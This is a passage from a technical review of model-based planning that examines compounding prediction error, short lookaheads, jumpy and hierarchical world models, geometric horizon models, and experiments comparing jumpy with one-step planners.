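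Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Aim Short to Reach Far*, prove that an agent can get stuck this way with no prediction error at all. In their example, an agent moves along a valley-shaped track, the curve $(s,s^2)$, towards a goal on the far slope at $s=2$. Each action moves it forward by at most $1/8$ in $s$, or leaves it in place. The planner predicts five actions exactly, finds the best possible plan and scores it by squared straight-line distance to the goal:

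$$D(s)=(s-2)^2+(s^2-4)^2.$$

A short lookahead can limit behaviour even when compounding error plays no part. Suppose the agent starts at $s=-1$, where $D=18$. Five full-length actions would take it to $s=-0.375$, where $D\approx 20.5$, because going down into the valley increases the distance to a goal high on the other side. Staying still scores better, so the agent stays still every time it replans, although it could reach the goal in 24 actions. The distance first falls below its starting value after 11 full-length actions, so a planner with a lookahead of 11 would set off.

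Liu and colleagues also show that the five-action planner can reach the goal with its lookahead unchanged if it aims at a series of nearby points along the track instead of the final goal. They tested this on four simulated tasks with goals 100 to 150 steps away, taking the nearby targets from recordings of earlier behaviour. With the same model and the same five-step search, average success rose from 9.2% when the planner aimed at the final goal to 59.8% when it aimed at the recorded targets. LeWorldModel's own planner, with a lookahead of 25, averaged 26.6%. When the task was to push a T-shaped block, the agent took a detour in all 89 successes with recorded targets, and it ended up stalled in 100 of the 125 failures with the final goal.

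The recordings accounted for much of the planner's success in those tests. They came from the same tasks, and the planner also received the number of steps between the start and the goal. An agent that copied the actions from the closest recording, without predicting anything, succeeded 83% of the time from the recorded starting positions and 65.6% of the time when those positions were slightly disturbed. So in familiar surroundings, an agent can often succeed without lookahead if it has a recorded route to follow.

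Replanning doesn't free a stuck agent, because the planner keeps no record of where the agent has been. *Escaping Latent Traps by Remembering* (2026) points out that the planner's scores depend only on the current state and the goal, so an agent that returns to a state gets the same scores as before and may cycle through a few states for the rest of the episode. More search helps only when the trap is shallow, because it examines the same scores in finer detail. The paper lowers the score of states the agent has already visited in that episode, which requires neither further training nor a longer lookahead.

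Sometimes planning fails because of the distance measure, which a better model of the dynamics would not fix. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) tested the measure in two navigation tasks by placing a ball at every permitted position and computing the latent distance between the resulting image and the goal image. The test involved no predictions, so compounding error could not affect it. Far from the goal, a position on the wrong side of a wall could still score better because it looked similar to the goal. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) found a related problem in LeWorldModel, whose latent distance stops increasing with real distance once the agent is far enough from the goal. In every failed episode, the agent had become trapped far from the goal.

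### What happens beyond the reliable range

An ordinary planner will still use a rollout that has become unreliable. If it looks ahead 60 steps but its model is accurate for only 20, it still simulates all 60, adds up the scores and picks the plan with the highest total. The *HaM-World* planner kept making 20-step plans on the finger-spinning task and lost most of its return as a result.

The planner's search also makes matters worse than the model's average error suggests. If the robot's model is accurate for 995 of 1,000 candidate plans but wrongly predicts in the other 5 that the gripper will pass straight through the barrier, a plan picked at random would contain this mistake once in 200 tries on average. A planner looking for the quickest way to the cup picks one of the five every time, since going through the barrier is quicker than going over it. This is model exploitation again, because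 the planner chooses the plan as a result of the model's mistake. A search for high scores is enough to cause it, without any intention to cheat.

*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) describes the same process in planners that use latent states. The search concentrates on action sequences where the model's errors make the outcome look better, so further optimisation can improve the predicted result while moving the plan further from the training data. Longer rollouts give the search more errors to exploit because they are more likely to leave the states that the model, reward estimates and value estimates were trained on. Researchers have also measured exploitation of model errors in a jumpy planner.

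Replanning gives only partial protection. When the gripper meets the barrier, the robot observes its real position and makes a new plan, but if the model still predicts that the gripper can pass through, the new plan will contain the same mistake. The robot then pushes against the barrier just as a short-sighted robot does. A longer lookahead would help the short-sighted robot, but this one needs a better model or a shorter lookahead.

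Compounding prediction error makes an agent's long plans bad but doesn't stop the agent from making them. Its plans will get shorter only if a designer sets a lower lookahead, or if the agent estimates its own uncertainty and uses that estimate to avoid unreliable plans.

TD-MPC, the predecessor of TD-MPC2, has a cut-off of the first kind. In *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2022), training starts with a lookahead of 1, which increases steadily in the early stages, because the model is inaccurate at first and its errors would dominate the planning. This is good direct evidence that designers shorten plans because of model error and lengthen them as soon as they expect the model to have improved.

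For agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings, Hansen and colleagues propose an uncertainty penalty that lowers a plan's score when the estimates from TD-MPC2's several value functions differ. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) applies a similar penalty to the value at the end of the rollout. Neither penalty sets a maximum number of steps, so a long plan can still score highest if the estimates are close, which is more likely in familiar situations than in new ones.

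### When a limit counts as accidental

An accidental limit is a bound on behaviour that comes from a technical weakness and that nobody chose or tested as a protection. Compounding error imposed such a limit only if the agent could not reach certain outcomes by any available route, including a value function, a trained policy or a set of intermediate targets. Compounding error must also have been the reason, meaning that the agent would have reached further if its designers had had a more accurate model and the chance to readjust the lookahead.

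Someone who chooses a cap on lookahead sets it to prevent a harm and checks that the agent can't get around it. A limit caused by compounding prediction error may be the same length, but only the chosen cap comes with a reason to keep it when a better model arrives.

By this definition, DreamerV3 had no accidental limit on lookahead, because it doesn't look ahead when it acts. Compounding error may affect its imagined training rollouts, but the critic's value estimates include rewards from well beyond them. The length of those rollouts also isn't clearly due to error. *Dream to Fly* (2025), which used DreamerV3 to fly a drone from camera images, describes 16 steps as a balance between the computation required and the ability to capture longer-term effects.

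Planning in TD-MPC2 and MuZero was at most partially limited. Short or unreliable rollouts could keep these systems from finding an unfamiliar long plan, but not from selecting actions that led toward a distant reward their value functions had been trained to predict. In Go, MuZero's model was good enough that even this partial limit is hard to see.

Compounding error is most likely to limit planning in planners without a value function, but even there it is seldom the only cause. V-JEPA 2-AC also worked reasonably well with longer lookaheads but took more time, so prediction error didn't force the choice of a one-step setting. *FF-JEPA* (2026) reports that extending the lookahead of a planner of this type makes the search require too much computation to be practical. It adds a second model, trained on successful demonstrations, to supply intermediate targets.

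The clearest case would be a planner that resembles agent A, faces a task with a long detour, and has a short lookahead because its designers found that longer rollouts misled it. *Learning Latent Goal Costs* says that a longer horizon can reveal the benefit of a detour but also compounds the model's errors. It lists the larger search as a drawback too, so error is not the only reason it gives against a longer horizon. Premise 2 is therefore right about some planners of this kind, but not about model-based agents in general, because several of the best-known ones were already acting for rewards hundreds of steps away while their models simulated a few steps or none.

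## How temporal jumps reduce compounding error

A planner that jumps 10 steps at a time feeds predictions back into its model far less often than a planner that takes single steps. But a jump is harder to predict than a single step, because more can happen in 10 steps than in one. Premise 3, that jumpy models remove the limit on lookahead, therefore depends on whether the error of one jump is smaller than the error that 10 single steps would accumulate. Which error is smaller varies with how the model represents the robot's actions during the jump.

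### Jumping over a list of actions

The most direct method gives the model the whole list of actions that the robot will take. Asadi and colleagues built such a model in 2019 from $H$ separate functions, one for each distance up to $H$ steps:

$$\hat T_h(s,a_1,\dots,a_h)\approx \text{the state } h \text{ steps after } s.$$

Each function learns from recorded stretches of behaviour: a state, the $h$ actions that followed it, and the state at the end. A rollout then works as follows:

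1. The policy chooses $a_1$ in the observed state $s$, and $\hat T_1(s,a_1)$ predicts the next state.
2. The policy chooses $a_2$ for that predicted state.
3. $\hat T_2(s,a_1,a_2)$ predicts the state after two steps, starting again from the observed state $s$.
4. The policy chooses $a_3$ for the new prediction, $\hat T_3$ starts from $s$ once more, and so on.

The policy uses the predicted states only to choose the next action, so the model never receives as input a state in which the gripper is halfway inside the barrier. A wrong prediction can still lead the policy to choose the wrong action. If a planner fixes all the actions in advance, as the cup-fetching robot's planner does, a wrong prediction can't change which actions are chosen.

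A multi-step model also changes the bound on the error in a rollout's value. For a one-step model, the error at step $h$ counts $H-h$ times. Asadi and colleagues prove a bound for the multi-step model in which each error counts once. The weights therefore add up to 9 instead of 45 for a 10-step rollout, and to 49 instead of 1,225 for a 50-step rollout. The comparison favours the multi-step model only if the error of $\hat T_h$ grows slowly with $h$.

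Asadi and colleagues argue that temporal jumps reduce compounding error. For a certain type of small network, they show that the part of the error that comes from having limited data grows at most in proportion to $h$, the number of steps in the jump. However, they treat the training error, which measures how badly the network fits its own data, as the same for every $h$, which is doubtful when small differences grow. Their proof keeps the network's weights so small that, when the network makes predictions from two different starting states, no single number in the prediction can differ by more than the distance between those states. If the real dynamics stretch differences by a factor of 1.1 per step, two states can end up 2.6 times as far apart after 10 steps. A network of this type couldn't fit such a jump, however much data it had.

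Some measurements support the method. Asadi, Misra and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Simple Approach to Multi-step Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested an earlier version on three simulated control tasks. The multi-step model generally predicted better than the one-step model, except on Acrobot, a swinging two-link arm, where the one-step model was better at predicting a short way ahead. They also trained both kinds of model on Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle. The one-step model predicted well for three frames and then deteriorated quickly, and its 10-frame predictions missed the ball in every example tested. The multi-step model placed the paddle correctly and sometimes the ball. Asadi and colleagues call these results preliminary, and the multi-step model still misplaces the ball too often to be a good guide for playing Breakout.

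Training $H$ functions takes about $H$ times as much computation as training one. A single network can replace them if it takes the number of steps ahead, $h$, as an input. *GeoWM* (2026) does this for depth maps, which are images that record how far away each visible surface is. Its network predicts the depth map $h$ steps ahead directly, and $h$ affects every layer.

A longer jump also gives the model more to learn. *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (2026) describes a trade-off between one-step models, which compound their errors, and direct multi-step prediction, which becomes a more complex learning problem as the horizon grows. For the simulated arm with 86 state numbers and 5 action numbers, a linear one-step model has 7,826 coefficients to estimate. Ten linear models, one for each distance up to 10 steps, have 97,610 in total. The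 paper also considers the compromise of training a one-step model to make the whole rollout accurate. This common way to reduce compounding error needs no jumps, so the limit on lookahead could loosen even if research on jumpy models stopped.

### Jumping over a skill

Giving a jump model a list of actions as input does not shrink the search. With four possible actions at each step, a 60-step plan made of six 10-step lists has about $10^{36}$ possibilities, the same number as with a one-step model. The number of possible inputs also quadruples with each step added to the jump, so any set of recordings covers a smaller fraction of them.

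Researchers therefore describe the jump with a *macro-action*, a single code that stands for a stretch of behaviour such as "raise the gripper above the barrier". The construction has four stages:

1. Train a repertoire of policies, or skills, and give each one a code $z$.
2. Collect examples of a starting state, a code, and the state $K$ steps later.
3. Train a model $\hat F(s,z)$ to predict the later state from the starting state and the code.
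4. Let the planner search over sequences of codes, while the chosen skill issues the motor commands.

With 20 skills, there are 64 million six-skill plans, which is still a large number but far smaller than $10^{36}$.

Asadi and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that early methods for modeling options needed a separate model for each option, so adding an option meant training another model from scratch. Farebrother and colleagues (2026) avoid this by making the code an input to one network. In their planner, the code is a subgoal, a state that the policy tries to reach, and the same network covers all the subgoals.

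A skill can also make the future easier to predict, because it reacts to what happens. If the robot replays a fixed list of motor commands while carrying a tall cup, a slight tilt at the start can grow until the cup falls. A skill that senses the tilt and corrects it shrinks such differences, so $L$, the factor by which each step multiplies them, can be below 1 for the skill even if it is above 1 for the list of commands. However, the planner can only combine what its skills already do. If none of them lifts the gripper high enough, no sequence of codes will get it over the barrier.

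### When a jump beats a chain of single steps

The bound for one-step rollouts extends easily to jumps. Suppose that a jump of $K$ steps from a real state misses by at most $e_K$, and that it stretches existing differences by at most $L^K$, just as $K$ single steps would. Let $D_n$ be the error after $n$ jumps. The old error gets stretched and a new one joins it:

$$D_{n+1}\le L^K D_n+e_K .$$

The first jump starts from an observed state, so $D_0=0$. After $n$ jumps the planner has simulated $H=nK$ environment steps, and

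$$D_n\le e_K\left(1+L^K+\dots+L^{(n-1)K}\right)=e_K\,\frac{L^H-1}{L^K-1}.$$

The one-step bound at the same distance is $e(L^H-1)/(L-1)$. Dividing the first by the second gives

$$\frac{\text{bound for jumps}}{\text{bound for single steps}}=\frac{e_K}{E_K},\qquad E_K=e\,\frac{L^K-1}{L-1},$$

where $E_K$ is the bound on the error that the one-step model accumulates over $K$ steps. Jumps have the lower bound exactly when $e_K$ is below $E_K$. The lookahead $H$ has cancelled out, so for a fixed $L$ the advantage is the same constant factor after 10 steps as after 1,000.

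In the earlier example, the one-step error $e$ was 0.01, $L$ was 1.1, and a plan stopped being useful when the error reached 1.0. The error after ten single steps is at most about 0.16. Suppose a 10-step jump has an error of only 0.04, a fourfold improvement. The useful lookahead rises from about 25 steps to about 39, or to 30 if the planner can only make whole jumps. The table applies the same fourfold improvement to other values of $L$.

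| Stretch per step, $L$ | Error of one 10-step jump | Useful lookahead, single steps | Useful lookahead, jumps | In whole jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.025 | 100 | 400 | 400 |
| 1.01 | 0.026 | 70 | 162 | 160 |
| 1.1 | 0.04 | 25 | 39 | 30 |
| 1.5 | 0.28 | 10 | 13 | 10 |

If errors only add up, a fourfold reduction in error makes the useful lookahead four times as long. If they grow exponentially, it adds at most $\ln 4/\ln L$ steps, which is about 15 for $L=1.1$ and 3 for $L=1.5$. A one-step model with a quarter of the error would gain just as much, so in this calculation a jump is another way of making the model more accurate, and errors still grow exponentially.

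These are ratios of upper bounds, and the ratios of actual errors can be different. With $L=1$ and one-step errors in independent random directions, ten errors of 0.01 typically add up to about 0.03, well below the bound of 0.1. A jump with an error of 0.04 would then be worse than ten single steps. To know which model is more accurate, researchers have to measure the error of both over the same $K$ steps.

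### What would lower the growth rate

A longer jump doesn't prevent error from growing exponentially. A single jump to the end of the plan never feeds the model's predictions back into it, but it still starts from a measurement, and sensors are never exact. Suppose the real dynamics multiply differences between states by 1.1 at every step, and the robot misreads the starting state by 0.001. Even a perfect model would be off by 1.0 after about 72 steps. A jumpy model can correctly predict a range of outcomes instead of a single one, but if the range covers half the table, it won't help the planner choose between two plans.

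When small differences grow quickly, a temporal jump alone only postpones the limit on lookahead. To plan much further ahead, the planner also needs those differences to grow more slowly. Skills that correct their own deviations can slow the growth, within the range of situations they can handle. The other option is to predict a more abstract state that leaves out fast-changing, unpredictable details. For example, it may be easy to predict whether a gripper will still be holding a cup 60 steps from now, even though the direction of the cup's wobble is unpredictable. If the high-level state records only the gripper's position and whether it holds the cup, an error about the wobble can't grow into other errors.

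In the table, lowering $L$ from 1.1 to 1.01 extends the useful lookahead of a one-step model from 25 steps to 70, which is more than the jump alone achieves. Both changes together extend it to 162 steps. These figures are inferences from the formula, not measurements, although experiments with hierarchical planners do suggest that their higher levels drop fast detail. Abstraction can also erase differences that matter, as *HaM-World* describes. If the cup is full, for example, the wobble decides whether the plan succeeds.

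The term "jumpy model" covers two kinds of progress with different implications for the safety argument. A model that only jumps should extend plans a great deal in stable situations but only modestly in unstable ones, while a model that also finds the right abstract state could extend them a great deal in both.

### Jumps of random length

The papers that most directly identify compounding error as a problem use a *geometric horizon model*, which predicts where the agent will be at a random future time. To pick that time, the sampling procedure continues after each environment step with probability $\gamma$ and otherwise stops, so nearer times are more likely. With $\gamma=0.9$, the average distance is 10 steps, but 12% of the samples are more than 20 steps ahead.

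For a policy $\pi$, the model learns the probability that the state at the stopping time falls in some set $X$:

$$m^\pi_\gamma(X\mid s,a)=(1-\gamma)\big[\Pr(S_1\in X)+\gamma\Pr(S_2\in X)+\gamma^2\Pr(S_3\in X)+\dots\big].$$

Here $S_1,S_2,\dots$ are the states that follow when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then obeys $\pi$.

Janner and colleagues introduced this kind of generative model in 2020, building on a much older method for environments with a small number of states. What makes it practical is that the distribution satisfies a Bellman equation, which relates the future seen from one state to the future seen from the next:

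$$m^\pi_\gamma(\cdot\mid s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,P(\cdot\mid s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[m^\pi_\gamma(\cdot\mid S',A')\big].$$

$P$ is the distribution of the next state, $S'$ is that next state and $A'$ is the action that the policy takes there. If the process stops after one step, the answer is the next state. If it doesn't, the problem starts again from the next state. Training follows the equation:

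1. Take a recorded state, action and next state.
2. With probability $1-\gamma$, use the recorded next state as the training target.
3. Otherwise, have the current model generate a future state, starting from the recorded next state, and use that as the target.
4. Adjust the model so that its predictions from the original state look more like the targets, and repeat.

The method needs only recordings of single steps, even to learn about futures hundreds of steps away. Those recordings can come from a policy other than $\pi$.

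The samples have no time stamps, so the model gives the robot's likely positions but not when it will be in them. Janner and colleagues show that a planner can compute a value without the times, by multiplying the average reward over the samples by $1/(1-\gamma)$. If the robot earns 1 for every step in which the cup is at its destination, and the cup arrives at step 60 and stays there, then with $\gamma=0.99$ about 55% of the samples show the cup in place, and the value is about $0.55\times100=55$. But Farebrother and colleagues (2026) note that this construction doesn't preserve facts about whole trajectories. It can estimate how much of the future the gripper spends touching the barrier, but not how often the gripper both touches the barrier and delivers the cup in the same attempt.

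A planner can also chain these jumps. By the formula Janner and colleagues derive for reweighting a chain, a discount factor of 0.99 requires 299 applications of a one-step model, but only 29 of a model trained with $\gamma=0.9$, 5 of one trained with $\gamma=0.98$, and 1 of one trained with $\gamma=0.99$.

Farebrother and colleagues combine this idea with skills. Their planner scores sequences of policies, each of which runs for a random time before the next takes over. It samples a state from the first policy's model, starts the second policy's model from that state, and continues to the end of the sequence. It then adds up the rewards of the sampled states, weighting each by the share of the discounted future that falls under its policy. If the objective has an average horizon of 100 steps and the first of two policies has samples that lie 50 steps ahead on average, each policy gets a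 weight of one half. The second jump starts from a predicted state, so error compounds again during planning, but over two jumps instead of a hundred steps.

### How the error moves into training

A geometric horizon model also relies on its own predictions, but it does so during training. In the third training step above, an earlier version of the model generates the target, and any mistake in the target passes into the new version. With $\gamma=0.99$, 99% of the targets come from the model and 1% from recordings.

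Janner and colleagues describe this as a trade-off. With a larger $\gamma$, the planner applies the model fewer times, so less error builds up during planning, but more builds up during training. They conclude that designers can choose any mixture of the two but can't avoid both at once. In their control experiments they set $\gamma$ to 0.8, which gives an average jump of only 5 steps.

A short calculation shows how the training error behaves. Suppose that each round of training misses its target by at most $\delta$, whatever the state and action. The target's own error is at most $\gamma$ times the error of the previous version of the model, because the rest of the target comes from recordings. If $\varepsilon_n$ is the model's error after $n$ rounds, then

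$$\varepsilon_{n+1}\le \delta+\gamma\,\varepsilon_n,$$

and the error settles at no more than $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. That is 10 times $\delta$ for an average jump of 10 steps, 100 times for 100 steps and 200 times for 200 steps. This bound grows in proportion to the horizon, and $L$ doesn't appear in it, since every generated target starts from a recorded next state and not from a predicted one.

The error $\delta$ can itself be hard to keep small, even though this approach appears to avoid exponential growth. When small differences between states grow quickly, neighbouring states have very different futures, and a network needs far more data to learn how the future depends on the current state. Because $\delta$ is the worst-case error, it also includes errors on states that rarely appear in the recordings. *Temporal Difference Flows* reports that earlier geometric horizon models struggled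 to predict accurately beyond 20 to 50 steps. On those figures, moving the error into training had not produced a long lookahead by 2025.

### How accurate the geometric models have become

In that paper, Farebrother and colleagues trace part of the problem to noise in training. Their models generate a state by *flow matching*, which starts from random numbers and moves them in small steps, along directions that a network has learned, until they form a plausible state. In the simplest version, an older copy of the model generates a finished future state, and the new model learns a path to it from fresh random numbers. Pairing that state with unrelated random numbers adds noise, which matters more as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The improved version, TD²-CFM, removes this source of noise by training the new model to copy the directions that the older copy follows along its own path.

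The tests used simulated tasks with an average horizon of 100 steps. For each of 64 starting states, they compared 2,048 states that the real policy visited with 2,048 that the model generated. The table gives the *earth mover's distance* between the two sets, which is the average distance the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. Lower is better, and the numbers are comparable only within a row.

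| Task group | GAN (older type of generator) | VAE (older type of generator) | Simplest flow method | TD²-CFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point in a maze | 0.203 | 0.410 | 0.062 | 0.021 |
| Walker | 24.5 | 111.7 | 13.5 | 11.9 |
| Cheetah | 24.0 | 83.8 | 12.3 | 10.6 |
| Quadruped | 36,772 | 60.3 | 15.7 | 14.5 |

TD²-CFM clearly beats the older generators. Compared with the simplest flow method, it cuts the distance by two thirds in the maze but by only 8% to 14% for the three walking and running robots. Value estimates improve more, with the squared error for the walker falling from about 225 to 28. As the average horizon grew from 5 to 100 steps on one maze task, the improved methods stayed accurate while the others got much worse.

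This comparison includes only geometric horizon models, so the results show that jumpy models improved a great deal, but not that they predict better than a one-step rollout of the same length.

The 2026 paper goes on to an average horizon of 200 steps, with $\gamma=0.995$. Its new training objective uses the model's shorter predictions to help teach it the longer ones. The researchers pick a smaller discount factor $\beta$ and split the Bellman equation into three parts:

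$$\begin{aligned}m^\pi_\gamma(\cdot\mid s,a)={}&(1-\gamma)\,P(\cdot\mid s,a)+\gamma\,\tfrac{1-\gamma}{1-\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[m^\pi_\beta(\cdot\mid S',A')\big]\\&+\gamma\,\tfrac{\gamma-\beta}{1-\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[m^\pi_\gamma(\cdot\mid S^+,A^+)\big].\end{aligned}$$

$S^+$ is a state that the short-range model predicts from the next state $S'$, and $A^+$ is the policy's action there. With $\beta=0.98$, the short-range model predicts an average of 50 steps ahead. The target is the recorded next state 0.5% of the time and a short-range prediction about 25% of the time. In the remaining 75% or so, the short-range model first jumps to $S^+$ and the long-range model continues from there. A prediction 200 steps ahead passes through about 4 links on average instead of 200, although the short-range model still has to learn its own 50 links.

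The drawback of the long links is that $S^+$ is a prediction, so this objective again starts the model from a state that may be wrong. Farebrother and colleagues warn that errors can compound and bias the result, and they apply the new objective to only 25% of each training batch in the maze tasks and 12.5% in tasks where a robot arm moves blocks.

The gain was largest over the longest distances. In the largest maze, which a simulated four-legged robot has to cross, the earth mover's distance fell from 7.29 to 5.25 (28%) for one family of policies and from 6.77 to 5.74 (15%) for another. The improvement was about 4% in the medium maze and 2% to 8% in the block tasks. The model also generated fewer states that the robot could reach only by walking through a wall. A planner's search exploits this kind of mistake, so the improvement may matter more than the average earth mover's distance suggests.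 However, at the distances the planner used, the better predictions hardly changed how often it succeeded.

In *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization*, Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026) directly compare geometric horizon models with a one-step model. They trained several models on maze trips of at most four cells and tested them on longer trips that the models could predict only by piecing the short ones together. At an average horizon of 100 steps, some of the methods were about equally accurate. As the horizon grew, error rose quickly both for the one-step rollouts and for a geometric horizon model trained with the TD²-CFM method, so jumping by itself did not prevent the growth in this test.

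Lawson and colleagues got the lowest error as the horizon increased by using more recorded data in training. They point out that recorded states make up less of the training signal as $\gamma$ rises, falling from 1% at an average horizon of 100 steps to 0.2% at 500. They replaced the short-range predictions in the horizon-consistency objective with states from later in the recordings. If those states lie 50 steps ahead on average, the recorded share at a horizon of 500 rises to about 10%, and the model's own predictions always start from a recorded state. Lawson and colleagues then used this version at an average horizon of 500 steps, but used the purely self-taught version only at 100 because it did worse at longer horizons.

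Training on real future states introduces its own bias, because each recording is finite and shows only what one policy did. A model trained only on these states also lost accuracy at long range because it couldn't join short trips together. The comparison covers a single maze with a very simple state, so it doesn't show how jumpy and one-step models compare in general.

Learning from its own predictions may be even harder for a model that works with images. Lawson and colleagues compressed camera views of a maze into latent states and used generated states as practice goals for a policy. The policy succeeded 33% of the time with goals from the model trained on its own predictions, 40% with goals from a model trained only on real futures, and 56% with the mixture. They attribute the 33% result to the difficulty of learning from a model's own predictions in an approximate, high-dimensional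 latent space, and they leave open how to train such models stably for robots that see only part of their surroundings.

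## Experiments comparing jumpy and one-step planning

To show that jumps help because less error compounds, researchers would need to compare two planners that differ only in their model and share the same search, measure of progress and choice of behaviour. Five studies from 2023 to 2026 compare a jumpy planner with one that takes shorter steps, but none of them changes only the model. In four of them, the jumpy planner did much better on long tasks. In the fifth, jumps made planning worse until the researchers restricted the search. Some of the papers also include smaller experiments that separate the possible causes, and these are better evidence on premise 3 than the main scores.

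### Prediction error over the same distance

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* reports the most direct measurement of error, using a system called HWM. HWM has two models that share one latent space. The lower model predicts the effect of motor commands. The upper model predicts, in one jump, the effect of a macro-action, which a network produces by compressing a sequence of motor commands into a few numbers. A planner at the upper level looks for macro-actions that lead to the goal. The predicted state after the first macro-action then becomes a subgoal for a second planner at the lower level.

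The researchers trained both models on recordings of real robot arms, showed them new starting images, and measured how far each prediction was from the latent state the robot actually reached. The lower model needed up to 16 chained predictions to predict two seconds ahead, while the upper model needed one. The lower model was more accurate up to about 1 second ahead, and the upper model was more accurate beyond about 1.5 seconds.

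The measured curves cross where a jump's error becomes smaller than the error that single steps accumulate, which is the condition given by the error bound. At the rate in this test, they crossed somewhere between 8 and 12 chained predictions. The short-step model was a fair baseline because its training penalised errors over whole rollouts as well as single predictions. So jumps can reduce error over longer distances even compared with a model trained to resist compounding. But the test covers only one jump, and a planner usually chains several.

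*Mind the Gap*, a July 2026 paper from the University of Amsterdam, measured prediction error over two consecutive jumps. Given the macro-actions from a real recording, its jumpy model had a squared error of 0.081 on the first jump. On the second jump, the error was 0.104 when the model started from the real intermediate state and about twice that, 0.216, when it started from its own prediction.

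### Success rates with and without jumps

The oldest of the five comparisons, a 2023 study by Zhang and colleagues, used a simulated robot arm with a red, a green and a blue object. They recorded the arm following simple policies, such as opening the gripper, moving along one axis, lifting the red object or holding it above the blue one. From the recordings they trained a continuous range of skills and a model that jumps 10 environment steps for any of these skills. The baseline used the same method with a step length of 1. Neither planner had further training on the test tasks.

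Farebrother and colleagues tested their planner, which plans over ready-made policies, on simulated tasks in which a four-legged robot crosses a maze or a robot arm moves up to four cubes. For the baseline, they trained a one-step model with the same architecture and training procedure as the jumpy one, omitting only the inputs that specify a policy and a time scale. A planner then used this model to choose among sequences of individual actions.

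HWM's experiments cover three kinds of task. In Push-T, an agent has to push a T-shaped block to a target position. In the maze tests, the agent faces layouts it never saw in training. In the third set, a real robot arm picks up a cup or a box and puts it down elsewhere, or opens and closes a drawer, given only one picture of the goal. The baseline in each was a *flat* planner, which uses the lower model alone.

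In October 2026, four of HWM's researchers and one new colleague published a successor, *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026). (Zhang here is Wancong Zhang, not the Jingwei Zhang of the 2023 study.) JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, a family of models that predict latent states instead of images. *H-JEPA* describes a stack of up to four models. Each model has its own latent space and predicts twice as far ahead as the one below it. The hardest test was AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot uses camera images to walk through a maze. The flat baseline was LeWorldModel, which Singh also tested.

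*Mind the Gap* also started from LeWorldModel. Its system, Hi-LeWM, keeps the original model frozen and adds an upper model and an upper planner based on HWM.

| Study | Task | Short-step planner | Jumpy planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2023 | Hold red object above green (return, at most 400) | 85 | 266 |
| Farebrother and colleagues | Long maze and cube tasks, relative success | 1 | about 3 |
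| *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* | Push-T, goal 25 / 50 / 75 steps away | 84% / 55% / 17% | 89% / 78% / 61% |
| Same | Hardest unseen mazes | 44% | 83% |
| Same | Real arm: cup / box / drawer | 0% / 0% / 30% | 70% / 60% / 70% |
| *H-JEPA* | AntMaze, three levels | 18% | 73% |
| *Mind the Gap* | Push-T, goal 25 / 50 / 75 steps away, unrestricted search | 94.0% / 52.7% / 18.0% | 89.3% / 38.7% / 15.3% |

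On Push-T, HWM's advantage grew from 5 percentage points for near goals to 44 for far ones. Compounding error would produce this pattern, but so would a search that gets harder with distance.

In every Push-T test and in AntMaze, a single prediction of the "flat" model spans five environment steps, so these tests compare short jumps with long ones. HWM's flat model for Push-T was trained only on single predictions, without the rollout training that the robot model had, so its errors probably compounded more. The paper also reports two results for the flat planner in the hardest mazes, 44% in the main comparison and 63% in a later one, so the gain over it is either 39 or 20 points.

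Model size doesn't explain HWM's results. On Push-T the upper model was three times as large as the lower one, so the researchers also tried a larger flat model. Success fell from the original flat model's 55% to 35% for goals 50 steps away, and from 17% to 15% for goals 75 steps away.

More levels of jumps did not always help. In AntMaze, two levels reached 39%, three reached 73% and four reached 63%. On Push-T, two levels did at least as well as the flat planner at every computing budget, but three did badly even with the largest. *H-JEPA* gives a shortage of training data as the likely reason. A model with more levels needs longer recordings, and many Push-T recordings are short. As a result, the three-level model trained on only 58% as many examples per pass through the data as the flat model, and the four-level model on 14%.

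### Did the jumpy planners look further ahead?

If jumps work by removing a limit on lookahead, the jumpy planners should do well because they plan further ahead. The appendix to the 2023 study tests this by giving the return for each planner at several lookaheads. The table shows returns on the task of holding the red object above the green one, each averaged over 50 episodes.

| Lookahead (environment steps) | One-step planner | Jumpy planner |
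|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 | – |
| 2 | 85 | – |
| 5 | 69 | – |
| 10 | 61 | 266 |
| 20 | – | 252 |
| 30 | 56 | 257 |
| 50 | 45 | 230 |

With a lookahead of 10 steps, the jumpy planner earned more than four times as much as the one-step planner, a gap of 205 points. It covered that distance with one prediction from an observed state, while the one-step planner chained ten, so compounding could account for some of the gap. But the one-step planner did almost as badly when it made only one prediction, where no error can compound, and its score with a lookahead of 10 was just 23 points below its best. With an accurate model, the extra steps might have raised the score a lot, so the 23-point drop doesn't measure the full effect of the errors. Still, such a small drop makes it hard to believe that errors account for most of the gap.

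The jumpy planner did best with a single jump. Its return was lower with five jumps than with one on all nine tasks, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that errors accumulated over the jumps. On this task, jumping raised the best lookahead from 2 environment steps to 10, but beyond 10 the trade-off between foresight and accuracy returned.

In AntMaze, the three-level jumpy planner succeeded four times as often as the flat planner, with a slightly shorter lookahead. The flat planner started with 23 predictions of 5 steps each, a lookahead of 115 environment steps. The top level of the jumpy planner started with 5 predictions of 20 steps each, a lookahead of 100. The flat planner's failures therefore weren't caused by a short lookahead, though chaining 5 predictions instead of 23 may well have reduced the error.

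HWM's maze experiments are the clearest case of a longer lookahead. On the hardest layouts, the flat planner looked 250 environment steps ahead, while the hierarchical planner started with 47 jumps of 10 steps, or 470 steps. The researchers had tried flat lookaheads of up to 275 steps. Success also varied with jump length. It was 50% with jumps of 6 steps, 78% with jumps of 12 and 75% with jumps of 14. With longer jumps, the planner chains fewer predictions but also makes fewer choices, so either could explain this result.

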